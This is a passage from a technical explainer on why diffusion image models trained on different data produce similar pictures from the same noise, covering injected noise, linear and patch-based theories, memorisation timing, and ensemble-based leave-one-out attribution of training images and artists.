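"The same noise" can mean only the starting array, or it can also include the injected noise, which is the fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) separated the two in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*. They used the two networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had trained on disjoint sets of 100,000 faces, with a 250-step version of the same sampler. In 100 trials they varied the network, the starting noise and the injected noise.

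The average cosine similarity between the finished faces was 0.91 when two runs shared their injected noise and 0.02 when they did not. Sharing the starting noise as well only raised the similarity from 0.89 to 0.93.

The sampler's update rule explains most of this. One step of the original version is

x′ = x + h · ( f(x) − x ) + γz, with γ² = ( (1 − βh)² − (1 − h)² ) σ²

where z is fresh Gaussian noise. The step removes a fraction h of the noise already in the picture, then adds enough new noise that the total falls only by a fraction βh. Kadkhodaie and colleagues set h to 0.01 and β to 0.1. Each step therefore removed 1% of the old noise, while the total fell by just 0.1%.

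If the steps are small and the denoiser's estimate does not itself depend on the starting noise, the share of the remaining noise variance that dates from the start is about

( σ / σ₀ )^( 2(1 − β)/β )

where σ₀ is the initial noise level. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 18. By the time the noise level has fallen by 10%, only about 15% of the variance comes from the starting array, and after a fall of 20% it is less than 2%. The sampler has replaced almost all the noise before the picture has taken shape.

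The assumption about the denoiser is roughly right at this stage. Emmerling and colleagues found that for about the first 50 steps, the denoiser's estimates all looked like a generic face, whatever noise they injected. The starting noise has little influence on the picture before fresh noise replaces it. Two runs with different starting noise but the same injected noise became almost identical within about 20 steps.

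Setting β to 1 makes γ zero, so the sampler becomes deterministic. The exponent is then also zero, which means all the remaining noise comes from the start. Each step shrinks the original noise pattern without replacing any of it, and the pattern is still there when the denoiser's output starts to favor one face over another. The starting noise therefore fully determines the image in a deterministic sampler, but has very little effect in one that injects this much new noise. So the results of Emmerling and colleagues don't conflict with the deterministic experiments of Zhang and colleagues or Wang and colleagues.

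They do show how easily an experiment could miss the agreement. Someone who used a sampler that injects noise and matched only the starting arrays would find almost no similarity between two models, and might wrongly attribute the difference to their training data.

To see when the injected noise matters most, Emmerling and colleagues replaced one fifth of the noise sequence at a time. Changes in the middle of sampling altered the final face most. Changes had less effect in the first fifth, since the estimate was still a generic face, and in the last fifth, when the face was largely settled. The middle is probably also where a slight difference between two models' denoisers is most likely to lead to a different face. That would fit the pair of faces from Kadkhodaie and colleagues that diverged halfway through sampling.

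### Agreement from 500 butterflies

Emmerling and colleagues also trained two U-Nets on separate sets of 500 butterfly photographs. Given the same injected noise, the two models drew highly similar butterflies. This is surprising, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks still produced distorted versions of their training images when trained on 1,000 faces, and Wang and colleagues' networks mostly copied theirs at that size.

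The similarity disappeared when the injected noise was different, so the shared noise must have contributed to it. Butterfly photographs are not so alike that any two would score as similar.

The short training is a more likely explanation. The butterfly networks went through their images 50 times, and the face networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues 1,000 times, so the butterfly training may have ended long before those networks could memorise anything. Emmerling and colleagues report that the butterfly networks were weak denoisers whose estimates still contained a lot of noise early in sampling. A weak denoiser may leave more of the shared noise pattern in the picture, which would make two outputs similar even if neither network had learned much about butterflies. Comparing the outputs with their nearest training images and repeating the test after longer training would help check this.

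The butterfly models also differed from the face models during sampling. Changing the first fifth of the injected noise was at least as disruptive as changing later parts, so only the face models currently support the finding that the middle matters most. The butterfly result shows that a small training set doesn't always lead to disagreement, but it is weak evidence that 500 images are enough to learn a population of pictures.

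### What about text prompts?

Most of this evidence comes from pictures 32 to 80 pixels wide that the models generated without a prompt. Many of the datasets contain a single kind of subject, such as faces or bedrooms. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more varied, but their pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

The evidence on models with class labels comes from models trained on the same data, so it doesn't show what happens when the images change. Zhang and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 models the same noise with each of the ten labels in turn. Different models drew similar pictures when the label was the same. A model without labels often drew a close match to one of the ten pictures that a labelled model made from the same noise. This suggests that adding a label keeps much of the existing link between noise and picture.

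The closest evidence for text prompts still comes from Georgiev and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who compared related versions of Stable Diffusion. None of these experiments trained two text-to-image models from scratch on non-overlapping sets of captioned images. The low-noise study also did not cover models that, like Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture.

There is some reason to expect less agreement when models generate images from prompts. A collection of a billion captioned images might contain only a few dozen relevant to an unusual request. Two models trained on half the collection each would have perhaps twenty of those images to learn from, so for that request they could be much like the face models with very small training sets. But a model can also learn from related images, as the CIFAR-100 model did when it needed fewer CIFAR-10 images. A useful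 experiment would measure agreement separately for common and rare prompts, because a high average could hide large differences for the rare ones.

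## Why do different training sets lead to similar pictures?

Random halves of a large image collection have almost the same average image and vary in almost the same ways. These statistics determine much of what a diffusion model draws from a given noise array. The rest seems to depend on how networks treat pictures that lie between their training images, and on ending training before the networks start to copy those images.

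The agreement is puzzling because a network that minimised its training loss perfectly would return only its own training images.

### Why a perfect denoiser would copy

The copying denoiser, the weighted average of training images described earlier, follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a noisy picture x came from one of n training images, each equally likely beforehand. Gaussian noise of level σ turns image xᵢ into x with a probability density proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). Dividing these densities by their sum gives the probability that x came from each image, which the copying denoiser uses as that image's weight.

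If two training images lie at squared distances of 100 and 102 from x, the nearer one gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other at σ = 1 and about 72 billion times at σ = 0.2. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that sampling reinforces this, because a training image's weight rises as the picture moves towards it, which pulls the picture closer still. More data would hardly help, because the copying would stop only if the number of training images grew exponentially with the number of pixel values in each image, according to Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*.

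Real networks behave differently from the copying denoiser when there is little noise. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues added a little noise to CIFAR-10 photographs outside the training set. The copying denoiser replaced each photograph with the nearest training image, while a trained U-Net returned something close to the original. With heavy noise, the two denoisers gave similar results.

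When little noise is added, the noisy training images occupy only small regions around the originals. The loss barely constrains the network between those regions, where new pictures have to come from. Two networks will draw the same new picture if they give the same outputs there.

### The linear account

Wang and colleagues start with a very simple denoiser that cannot copy. At each noise level, a linear denoiser multiplies the noisy picture by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed array. Its expected squared error involves only the averages of pixel values and of products of two pixel values. Only two statistics of the training set can therefore affect it: the average image μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together. The best linear denoiser is

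f(x, σ) = μ + Σ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ (x − μ)

where I is the identity matrix. The formula is easier to read one principal component, or pattern, at a time. A pattern's eigenvalue λ is the variance of its amount across the images. The denoiser multiplies the amount of the pattern in x − μ by

λ / (λ + σ²)

With a noise variance of 1, the denoiser keeps 99% of a pattern with variance λ = 100 and about 1% of a pattern with λ = 0.01. In photographs, the high-variance patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and the low-variance ones are fine detail.

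The sampling map follows directly. Let c be the amount of one pattern in x − μ. When a deterministic sampler takes very small steps, c changes with the noise level according to

dc/dσ = ( c − λc/(λ + σ²) ) / σ = σc / (λ + σ²)

The solution is proportional to √(λ + σ²). Between the initial noise level σ_T and zero, c therefore shrinks by a factor of √( λ/(λ + σ_T²) ). For all the patterns together,

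x₀ = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ_T² I)^(−½) (x_T − μ)

where x_T is the starting noise and x₀ the finished picture. When σ_T is large, the amount of a pattern in the finished picture is roughly √λ times the amount in the starting noise, measured in units of σ_T. If the noise array happens to be slightly brighter on the left than on the right, the picture will be too, by an amount that depends on how much the training images vary in that way. As the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* puts it, features of the finished picture already have a faint origin in the noise.

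Two large random splits of a dataset have nearly the same mean μ and covariance Σ, so their linear models turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for two sets of 30,000 portraits. The linear models' pictures also resembled those from U-Nets and transformers trained on the same splits.

They also altered the starting noise of a trained U-Net along particular patterns. Weakening the noise in the 50 strongest patterns gave a clean face on a plain grey background, and strengthening it produced visible flaws. Changing the 200 weakest patterns barely changed the picture. So even in a real network, the covariance of the data helps determine which parts of the noise affect the picture.

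### What a limited number of images does

A model sees the covariance of its own training set, not that of the wider population. Wang and colleagues used random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large matrices with random entries, to work out the consequences. Averaged over many possible training sets, the linear denoiser behaves like the ideal one with the noise variance σ² replaced by a larger value κ. For d patterns and n images, κ is the positive solution of

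κ = σ² + (κ/n) · ( λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + κ) )

Suppose the data consist of 100 independent patterns, each with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. With 10,000 images, κ is about 0.101, so the denoiser is almost the same as the ideal one. With 100 images, κ is about 0.37, and the denoiser keeps 73% of each pattern instead of the ideal 91%.

The loss is proportionally greatest for weak patterns, which the denoiser treats as noise. Models trained on too few images therefore draw pictures that are too close to the average and lack fine detail. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues' networks drew smooth, average-looking faces after training on 3,000 portraits. Their outputs also varied too little along the middle and weaker patterns, and this shortfall disappeared at around 30,000 images. All models trained on sets of the same size share this error, so it doesn't make their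 pictures differ.

Disagreement comes from the random differences between training sets. Let v be a direction of unit length, meaning some particular pattern in the output. Across training sets of size n, the variance of the denoiser's output along v is approximately

Var[ v · f(x, σ) ] ≈ κ²/(n − q) · A(v) · A(x − μ), where A(u) = uᵀ Σ (Σ + κI)⁻² u

and q is roughly the number of patterns whose variance exceeds κ. The formula has three factors.

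The factor A(v) depends on which detail of the output is compared. For a principal component with variance λ, it equals λ/(λ + κ)², where κ is the effective noise level, and is largest when λ = κ. Whatever the training set, the denoiser keeps patterns with variance well above κ and removes those with variance well below it. Its treatment of patterns with variance close to κ depends on the particular training images. As the noise falls during sampling, these sensitive patterns change from broad to fine. When Wang and colleagues compared linear denoisers trained on two sets of 1,000 faces, the differences looked like the blurred outline of a face at heavy noise and like small highlights at light noise.

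The factor A(x − μ) depends on the noisy picture. Denoisers disagree more on pictures that lie far from the average along high-variance patterns, because a small error in a multiplier has a larger effect when the number it multiplies is large. For linear denoisers trained on 1,000 images each, this factor predicted the disagreement on individual noisy pictures with a correlation of 0.94 at a noise variance of 1.

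The remaining factor is the size of the training set, n. When n is large, the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, so the typical difference between two models falls in proportion to 1/√n.

Between linear models trained on different images, the largest absolute differences in the finished picture are in the strongest patterns, because these make up more of the picture. Those differences start shrinking even with small training sets, while differences in the weak patterns start shrinking only with far more images. The networks behaved similarly, in that more data mainly reduced their disagreement about broad patterns.

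### Removing one point from a line

The effect of removing one training example is easiest to see in one dimension. The variance formula does not quite apply there, because it leaves out a term that matters when v and x − μ point the same way, but the effect is simple to calculate directly.

Let the training data be n numbers with a known mean of zero and an average square of 1. Starting from a very high noise level, the linear model turns a standard Gaussian number z into √λ · z, where λ is the average square of the training data. The output scale √λ is therefore 1. Removing a point three standard deviations from the mean takes 9 away from the sum of squares, which gives

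λ′ = (n − 9)/(n − 1), so √λ′ ≈ 1 − 4/n

Removing a point k standard deviations from the mean of a training set of n points reduces the output scale by a fraction of about (k² − 1)/(2n). For a point three standard deviations out, that is about 0.4% when n = 1,000 and 0.004% when n = 100,000. Removing a point one standard deviation from the mean leaves the scale unchanged, and removing one closer to the mean makes the outputs slightly more spread out.

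If the data are Gaussian, the output scales of two models trained on separate samples of n points typically differ by about 1/√n, which is 3.2% for 1,000 points and 0.32% for 100,000. In this example, removing one fairly extreme point from 100,000 changes the output about 80 times less than replacing all of them. If the linear account holds, close agreement between models trained on disjoint splits is good evidence that removing a typical image would change very little.

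### How well does it fit real networks?

Lukoianov and colleagues measured how accurately several formulas predict a trained U-Net's pictures from the same starting noise. They used r², the share of the variation in pixel values that a prediction accounts for. It equals 1 for a perfect match and can be negative if a constant would have done better. They also trained a second network on the same data from different initial weights, which gives an idea of how good a prediction could be. The figures are averages over 128 pictures:

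| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The linear denoiser works well for centred faces, where the average image is already a face. On the other two datasets, it accounts for less than half of the variation, while the second network accounts for far more. The two networks must therefore share much that the mean and covariance don't capture. Both were trained on the same images, so the comparison can't show whether networks trained on disjoint sets would share as much.

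Training sets with the same mean and covariance may still lead real networks to draw different pictures. Suppose one model trains on portraits and another on the same portraits reflected through the average image μ, so that each image x becomes 2μ − x. The two sets have the same mean and covariance, so linear models trained on them would draw identical pictures. Real networks would presumably draw ordinary faces when trained on the first set and faces with reversed tones when trained on the second.

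Wang and colleagues also found that pictures closer to the linear prediction agreed better across splits, but the correlation was only 0.244, so closeness to the prediction accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement. The low correlation is weaker evidence against the linear account than it may seem, because the shared mean and covariance could make all the pictures much more alike, by a similar amount, without explaining why some noise arrays give better agreement than others.

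The variance law addresses that narrower question with modest success. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 portraits at 64 × 64 pixels, the rank correlation between predicted and observed disagreement was 0.33 over 1,000 noise arrays. The prediction used only the population's covariance and the number of images. But the networks disagreed much more than the theory predicted. One likely reason is that a linear map can't produce forks like the one Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw halfway through sampling.

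Wang and colleagues also trained some U-Nets for 250,000 steps instead of the usual 50,000. The networks' pictures first moved towards the linear prediction and then slowly away from it, and agreement between splits declined as they moved away. This fits the linear account, but networks that start to copy their own training images would also move away from both the linear prediction and each other.

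The earlier test with uneven splits has a similar ambiguity. Sorting portraits by one pattern made models disagree more, but it probably changed other things besides the mean and covariance, such as the kinds of background, so the result doesn't show which statistics matter most.

### Patterns that follow the picture

Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose that networks favour a particular family of denoisers. For their networks, which have no additive constants, the output can be written exactly in terms of the denoiser's derivatives:

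f(x) = λ₁(x) ⟨x, e₁(x)⟩ e₁(x) + λ₂(x) ⟨x, e₂(x)⟩ e₂(x) + …

Here ⟨x, e⟩ is the amount of pattern e in x. Like the linear denoiser, the network breaks the picture into patterns and shrinks each one, but its patterns and multipliers depend on the picture. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and through its smooth regions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. If such patterns suit photographs in general, the network has less to learn from the data, so two training sets can lead to the same denoiser with fewer images.

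They tested the idea on artificial images whose best denoiser is partly known. For images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, wave patterns of this kind are close to the best choice, and the networks' error fell at nearly the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

Pictures of a single disk gave a different result. The disks varied in only five ways (horizontal and vertical position, size, and the brightness of disk and background), so at light noise the best denoiser keeps just five patterns. The network kept those five but also some unnecessary waves, which made it less accurate. Since the data didn't require these waves, the tendency to keep them must come from the network or its training.

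Kadkhodaie and colleagues also applied the same random rearrangement to the pixels of every face. A perfect denoiser would do as well as on the original faces, because it could put the pixels back, remove the noise and shuffle them again. So would the linear denoiser, since shuffling only reorders the entries of μ and Σ. The trained network did much worse on the shuffled faces, so mean and covariance can't fully explain what networks learn. The relationship between neighbouring pixels, which convolutional networks rely on, also matters.

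### Pictures made of patches

Kamb and Ganguli worked out what this reliance on neighbours should produce. A convolutional network with small filters computes each output pixel from the area around it and applies the same rule across the picture. They derived the denoiser with the lowest loss under these two constraints. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch in every training image, then averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving closer matches more weight. It therefore copies patch by patch, and different parts of a picture can come from different training images.

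The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The copying denoiser can draw only those two images. With 3 × 3 patches, the constrained denoiser can draw any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

This would also explain why models trained on disjoint splits agree, because small patches recur far more often than whole images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) counts the possible images and patches for a related type of model, in which each pixel takes one of K values. There are K¹⁰²⁴ possible images of 32 × 32 pixels but only K²⁵ possible patches of 5 × 5. Two datasets with no images in common can therefore contain nearly the same small patches. The argument is weaker when the patches are large or the datasets are small.

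Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicted the individual pictures generated by purely convolutional networks with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and dataset. It also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which occur because distant parts of the picture develop independently late in sampling. But Kamb and Ganguli had to set the patch size at each noise level by measuring the trained network. For a U-Net with self-attention, which can relate distant parts of a picture, the formula's median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying denoiser on the same pictures.

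Lukoianov and colleagues argue that this local behaviour comes from the data. They measured which area of the input affects an output pixel, and found similar areas for a U-Net and a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, although a transformer isn't restricted to neighbouring pixels. The areas also resembled those of the linear denoiser, which depend only on the covariance of the data. In a network trained on centred faces, the areas changed shape with the position of the output pixel and were not simple neighbourhoods.

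They then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a colour chosen at random for each image, so that the pixels under the letter varied together. A U-Net trained on these images developed W-shaped areas of influence. Evidently, the covariance of the data can make even a convolutional network use distant pixels.

Their own formula keeps the comparison with training images but uses the covariance to choose which pixels to compare. Its r² was 0.59 on CIFAR-10, 0.90 on faces and 0.49 on digits, higher than the linear denoiser's on all three. In the same test, Kamb and Ganguli's model scored 0.30, 0.80 and 0.28. A similar model by Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, scored 0.52, 0.73 and 0.30.

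The r² of 0.30 on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli report for their own networks. Both groups used networks without self-attention, so the difference may come from other features of the networks, the sampling steps or how the patch sizes were fitted. Until the difference is explained, r² values from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

The results from the shuffled faces and the letter W are compatible. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues put the shuffled pixels back in order, the network's patterns still followed the shape of the face, though less cleanly than usual, so the network had found some of the structure in the data even though its architecture was badly suited to it. The structure therefore seems to come largely from the data, while the architecture affects how easily a network learns it. This also fits the finding that U-Nets and transformers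 trained on disjoint sets of portraits produce similar pictures, which would be surprising if the architecture determined the picture.

### Copying takes longer to learn

Bonnaire and colleagues found that a large network often does learn to copy its training images, given enough training. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels and tracked the quality of the pictures, measured by FID, and the share that were copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

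With a network of 4 million parameters, the pictures became good after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. The network began copying training images only after about 300 steps per image in the set, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Between these two points, the network draws good new pictures, and this period gets longer as the training set grows. Wider networks reached both points sooner, by about the same factor.

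Larger training sets delay copying even when the networks see each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using every training image at every step, so that after a given number of steps, all the networks had seen each of their images the same number of times.

Their explanation is that the copying denoiser has a smooth part, which is close to the ideal denoiser for the whole population, and a jagged part that depends on the individual images. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. In a simplified network they could analyse exactly, the error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−aτ), where τ is training time and a is a rate. The components shared by the population have high rates that don't depend on n, the number of training images. Those specific to the training set have low rates and take time proportional to n to learn.

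Early in training, the U-Nets' loss was almost the same on training faces and unseen ones, so they had learned very little specific to their own training images. Two networks trained on disjoint splits should produce the most similar pictures during this period. If the training set is large enough, a network of fixed size may never leave this period, because it has too few parameters to store all the images.

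The figure of 300 steps per image does not hold for every training setup. Wang and colleagues' networks mostly copied sets of 1,000 images after only 50,000 steps, or 50 per image. However, they used a different optimiser, Adam, which often learns in fewer steps. Bonnaire and colleagues also saw both stages arrive much sooner with Adam, on synthetic data. Their networks had at most 16 million parameters, so the timing for a large commercial generator is unknown.

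### What removing images should do

These explanations are compatible. Slow learning of the jagged part explains why networks don't copy, while the covariance, the wave patterns and the patches describe what networks learn in the meantime. The explanations differ more in what they imply about the effect of removing part of the training data.

Under the linear account, the effect of removing images depends on their share of the data's variation. Suppose a painter's works make up 1% of a collection, and their variance along some pattern is ten times the average. If the mean stays the same, removing them reduces the amount of that pattern in the outputs by about 5%. If their variance were average, removing them would not change that amount.

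A pattern found in only one of n training images would disappear completely from a linear model's pictures if that image were removed. Few people would notice, because the model would typically have drawn the pattern at only 1/√n of its original strength, or 1% for 10,000 images.

According to the patch account, the effect of removing images depends on whether the remaining images contain similar patches. Removing a painter's work should change little if many other painters use similar brushwork, even if the paintings as a whole are unlike anything else in the collection. But a distinctive signature or ornament might disappear from the outputs, and the change could spread to other parts of the picture because later steps build on earlier ones. For generators that use attention, similar patches may not be enough to keep the picture the same, because the arrangement of larger parts could also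 depend on the removed works.

The harmonic account gives no formula for how removing training images changes the picture. If the harmonic patterns suit photographs in general, removing one image should seldom matter, but the account gives no threshold for how rare a subject must be before removing one image of it matters.

Only the training-time account predicts that removing the same data can have different effects on the same network. The removal should matter little if training stopped well before copying began, and much more if training continued for many steps on few images. An experimenter could test this by saving both models at several points during training and measuring the effect of the removal at each point against a separate noise floor.

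## Does a picture change when one image, person or artist is left out?

Leaving out one image, person or artist usually changes a picture only slightly if the training set is large. This is the main result of Dai and Gifford, who trained image generators on up to 162,770 images, removed each training image, person or artist in turn, and measured how much each removal changed a picture. The largest change shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay, and this trend held in every check they ran. It is less clear how much of the measured change comes from the missing data, and there is little evidence for artists or for prompts that name someone.

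### The counterfactual radius

Let y be a picture from a model trained on the data D, with sampling noise ε and prompt c. For each unit u, its leave-one-out counterfactual is

y_u = G(θ(D∖u, r), ε, c)

The counterfactual radius of y is its distance from the counterfactual that differs most:

R(y) = max_u d(y, y_u)

A small radius means that removing any single unit doesn't change the picture much. The radius depends on whether a unit is an image, a person or an artist, and it doesn't cover removing two units together. Whether a small radius also means that no artist helped cause the picture is a separate, more philosophical question.

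The obvious way to compute a radius is to retrain the model once for each unit, with that unit left out. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) used 50,000 artworks by 2,108 artists, and training one model took a few days. Leaving out each artist in turn would require 2,109 models, including the one trained on every artist. At two days each, training them all on one machine would take more than eleven years.

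### Switching off part of an ensemble

Their solution is the diffusion ensemble, a generator made of n separately trained denoisers, its members. Each member trains on only part of the data. At every sampling step, all the members estimate the clean image and the ensemble uses the average:

f(x, σ) = ( f₁(x, σ) + … + f_n(x, σ) ) / n

Dai and Gifford remove a unit by switching off every member that trained on it and averaging the rest. This step, which they call ablation, requires no retraining.

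Averaging works here because separately trained denoisers largely agree. Dai and Gifford (2023) pointed out in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that this wasn't obvious in advance. If the members' maps from noise to pictures differed by a rotation of the noise, the average of their pictures might not look like anything.

Each unit gets a unique code word of n zeros and ones, and member i trains on the unit if digit i is 1. All the code words contain the same number of ones.

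With six members and three ones per word, there are 20 possible words, enough for 20 units, and each member trains on ten units. Members 1, 2 and 3 train on the unit with the word 111000, so removing it leaves members 4, 5 and 6. Every other word has at least one 1 in the last three places, so every other unit still has a member that trained on it. If words could have different numbers of ones, removing this unit could also remove others, such as a unit with the word 110000.

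The other 19 units no longer have equal weight, though. Nine keep one of their three members, nine keep two, and one keeps all three. In 2023 Dai and Gifford proved that avoiding this imbalance completely would take at least as many members as units, which would defeat the purpose of the ensemble.

Most of the ensembles in the 2024 preprint had 22 members, each trained on about half the data. With 22 members and eleven ones per word, there are 705,432 possible code words, over four times the number of images in the largest training set. With 33 members, there would be more than a billion. Generation is still slow because the ensemble has to draw a new picture for every removal. Computing all the counterfactuals of a single picture could take days for a training set of 50,000 separate images.

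To test how well such ensembles generate pictures, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same training sets as the ensembles. An ensemble's FID rarely differed from the matching single model's by much more than a factor of two. Ensembles did relatively worse with little data, when their pictures were blurry, and relatively better with more. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues studied ensembles whose members all train on the full dataset. Averaging slightly lowered the training loss but didn't reliably improve FID. So an ensemble can generate usable pictures, but it isn't equivalent to a single network.

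### The radius falls as the training set grows

The main experiment used 24 ensembles and seven image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA (celebrity photographs), MetFaces (art) and ArtBench (art). The training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 images. A unit was one image in 16 ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. Dai and Gifford generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and averaged their radii.

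They then fitted a power law,

average radius = a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of training images and a and b are constants. The fit had an R² of 0.85 when they measured distance in pixels and 0.59 when they used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Both downward slopes were statistically significant.

Pooling the collections makes the fit hard to interpret. The smallest training sets contain digits and clothing, and the largest contains faces. Digits are mostly pure black and white, so moving a stroke slightly produces a large pixel distance. Some of the slope could therefore come from the type of picture. Comparisons within one collection are more convincing, and several checks below are of that kind.

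One ensemble, trained on 1,336 artworks, drew a picture whose nearest training image, measured in pixels, was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Leaving out Campin's works changed the picture considerably. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, drew a picture whose nearest training image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and that picture stayed largely the same when Jones's works were left out.

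The radii were also smaller for the largest training sets than for the smallest when Dai and Gifford looked at images, persons and artists separately. The p-values were below 10⁻⁴ for images, 10⁻⁵³ for persons and 10⁻²² for artists. But each generated picture counts as one observation in these tests. A tiny p-value is good evidence that two ensembles differ, but it doesn't show that training set size is the reason or that the difference is large.

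### Fourteen digits that never changed

A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when colour values are continuous, because some tiny difference always remains. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits in which every pixel is either black or white. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 (about 0.4%) had a radius of zero, meaning that every counterfactual matched the original in every pixel.

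Details that Dai and Gifford gave in 2024 make this result harder to compare with the others. They randomly divided 59,984 training digits into 190 units, so each removal took out about 316 digits, which makes an unchanged picture more impressive. But each of the ensemble's 20 members trained on only a tenth of the data, so only two members trained on any given unit. Removing a unit therefore left 18 members running, whereas in the usual design a removal switches off half the members.

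The 14 digits prove that a picture can survive every one of these removals, but we can't tell from them how often that would happen with photographs, or with one network instead of an ensemble.

### Losing members also moves the picture

Removing a unit from a 22-member ensemble changes the picture even if the unit has no influence, because the average of eleven members differs slightly from the average of all 22.

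The size of this side effect is easy to estimate. Let s be the typical distance between one member's output and the average that a very large number of such members would give. If the members' deviations are independent, the average of all n members and the average of the m that remain typically differ by

s · √( 1/m − 1/n )

With 11 of 22 members remaining, this is about 0.21s. Two members typically differ by 1.41s. If the finished picture changes in proportion, switching off half the ensemble moves it about 15% as far as swapping one member for another.

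Models trained on different images agree more as their training sets grow, so s falls. The radius of an ensemble would then fall too, even if each unit's influence stayed the same, which affects how to interpret attribution decay.

The one-dimensional example from the previous section suggests how large the side effect might be. Removing a point three standard deviations from the mean changed the scale of the outputs by about 0.4% with 1,000 training points and 0.004% with 100,000. Switching off half the members of a 22-member ensemble would typically change the scale by about 0.5% and 0.05%, whichever point is removed. So the two effects are about equal with 1,000 points, but the side effect is roughly twelve times larger with 100,000. The radii of the large ensembles may mostly measure the loss of members.

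An early experiment suggests this is a real problem. In 2023 Dai and Gifford trained a seven-member ensemble on seven kinds of digit, treating each kind as a unit, so removing one kind left four members. Removing the kind of digit that the picture showed turned it into another digit 93% of the time. Removing a different kind still changed the digit 43% of the time, and they couldn't determine how much of that came from the missing data and how much from the smaller ensemble. By the formula above, the side effect is about 50% larger with seven members than with 22.

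The basic finding still holds, because the side effect generally adds to the distance between the original and the counterfactual. If the radius is small, any one unit is therefore unlikely to have a large influence. The rate of decline, however, is hard to interpret. The radius of a large ensemble is best read as a rough upper limit on how much any one unit matters to that ensemble.

Taking the maximum over all units also works against the finding, because the largest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the largest of a few. For a normal distribution, the largest of 256 draws is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50,000 is about 4.2 above. If removals had the same spread of effects at every size, the radius would grow with the number of units, but it fell.

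Dai and Gifford also checked the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the distances. These also fell as the training data grew, but the relation was weaker for the lower percentiles. If the loss of members were the only cause, the typical distance should fall at least as clearly as the largest. A few units probably had unusually strong effects in the small training sets, and such effects became rarer or weaker in the large ones.

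A control that takes little computation would help settle this. With 22 members and 50,000 units, more than 650,000 of the possible code words are not assigned to any unit. Switching off the eleven members in an unused word removes as many members from the ensemble as a real removal does, but doesn't completely remove any unit. Comparing the resulting changes with those from real removals would show how much the missing unit itself contributed.

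### In what sense is the removal exact?

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls ablation the "first exact method" for efficient large-scale deletion. It is exact in the sense that no remaining member has trained on the removed unit. Earlier methods only estimated what the model would do without that unit.

But if the unit had never existed, Dai and Gifford would have built a full ensemble, not the smaller one. Murata and colleagues make the same objection. In 2023 Dai and Gifford proved that the expected outputs of the two ensembles get closer as the number of possible code words grows relative to the square of the number of units. With 22 members, though, their upper bound on the gap is informative only up to about 700 units, because beyond that it exceeds the largest possible gap.

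In the 2024 preprint's face and art ensembles, a left-out picture could also affect the result through the autoencoder, the network that compresses and restores images. These ensembles worked on compressed pictures, and most used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. Dai and Gifford note that it was trained on a vast collection that may include some of the same pictures, and that switching off denoisers doesn't affect it. For some of the face ensembles, they avoided the overlap by training a simple autoencoder on a separate part of CelebA. The effect is probably small, since the autoencoder doesn't decide what the picture shows.

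### Does averaging hide the influence of one image?

In a typical ensemble, each network trains on half the images, so only half the networks train on any given image. Averaging should therefore halve the image's effect, but the image is also twice as large a share of the training data for each network that includes it. If influence is proportional to that share, the two factors cancel, and the ensemble depends on the image about as much as a single network trained on all the images.

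This no longer holds when a network memorises an image. A single network might then reproduce the image outright. In the ensemble, only half the members pull the picture towards the memorised image, so the result may be a blend. Removing the image would then change the ensemble's picture less than the single network's.

Memorisation is most common with small training sets, so dilution would mainly lower the radii there and make attribution decay look weaker than it is. Dilution is more of a concern with large training sets, because it could hide the occasional image that a single network would have copied.

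### Checking against retraining

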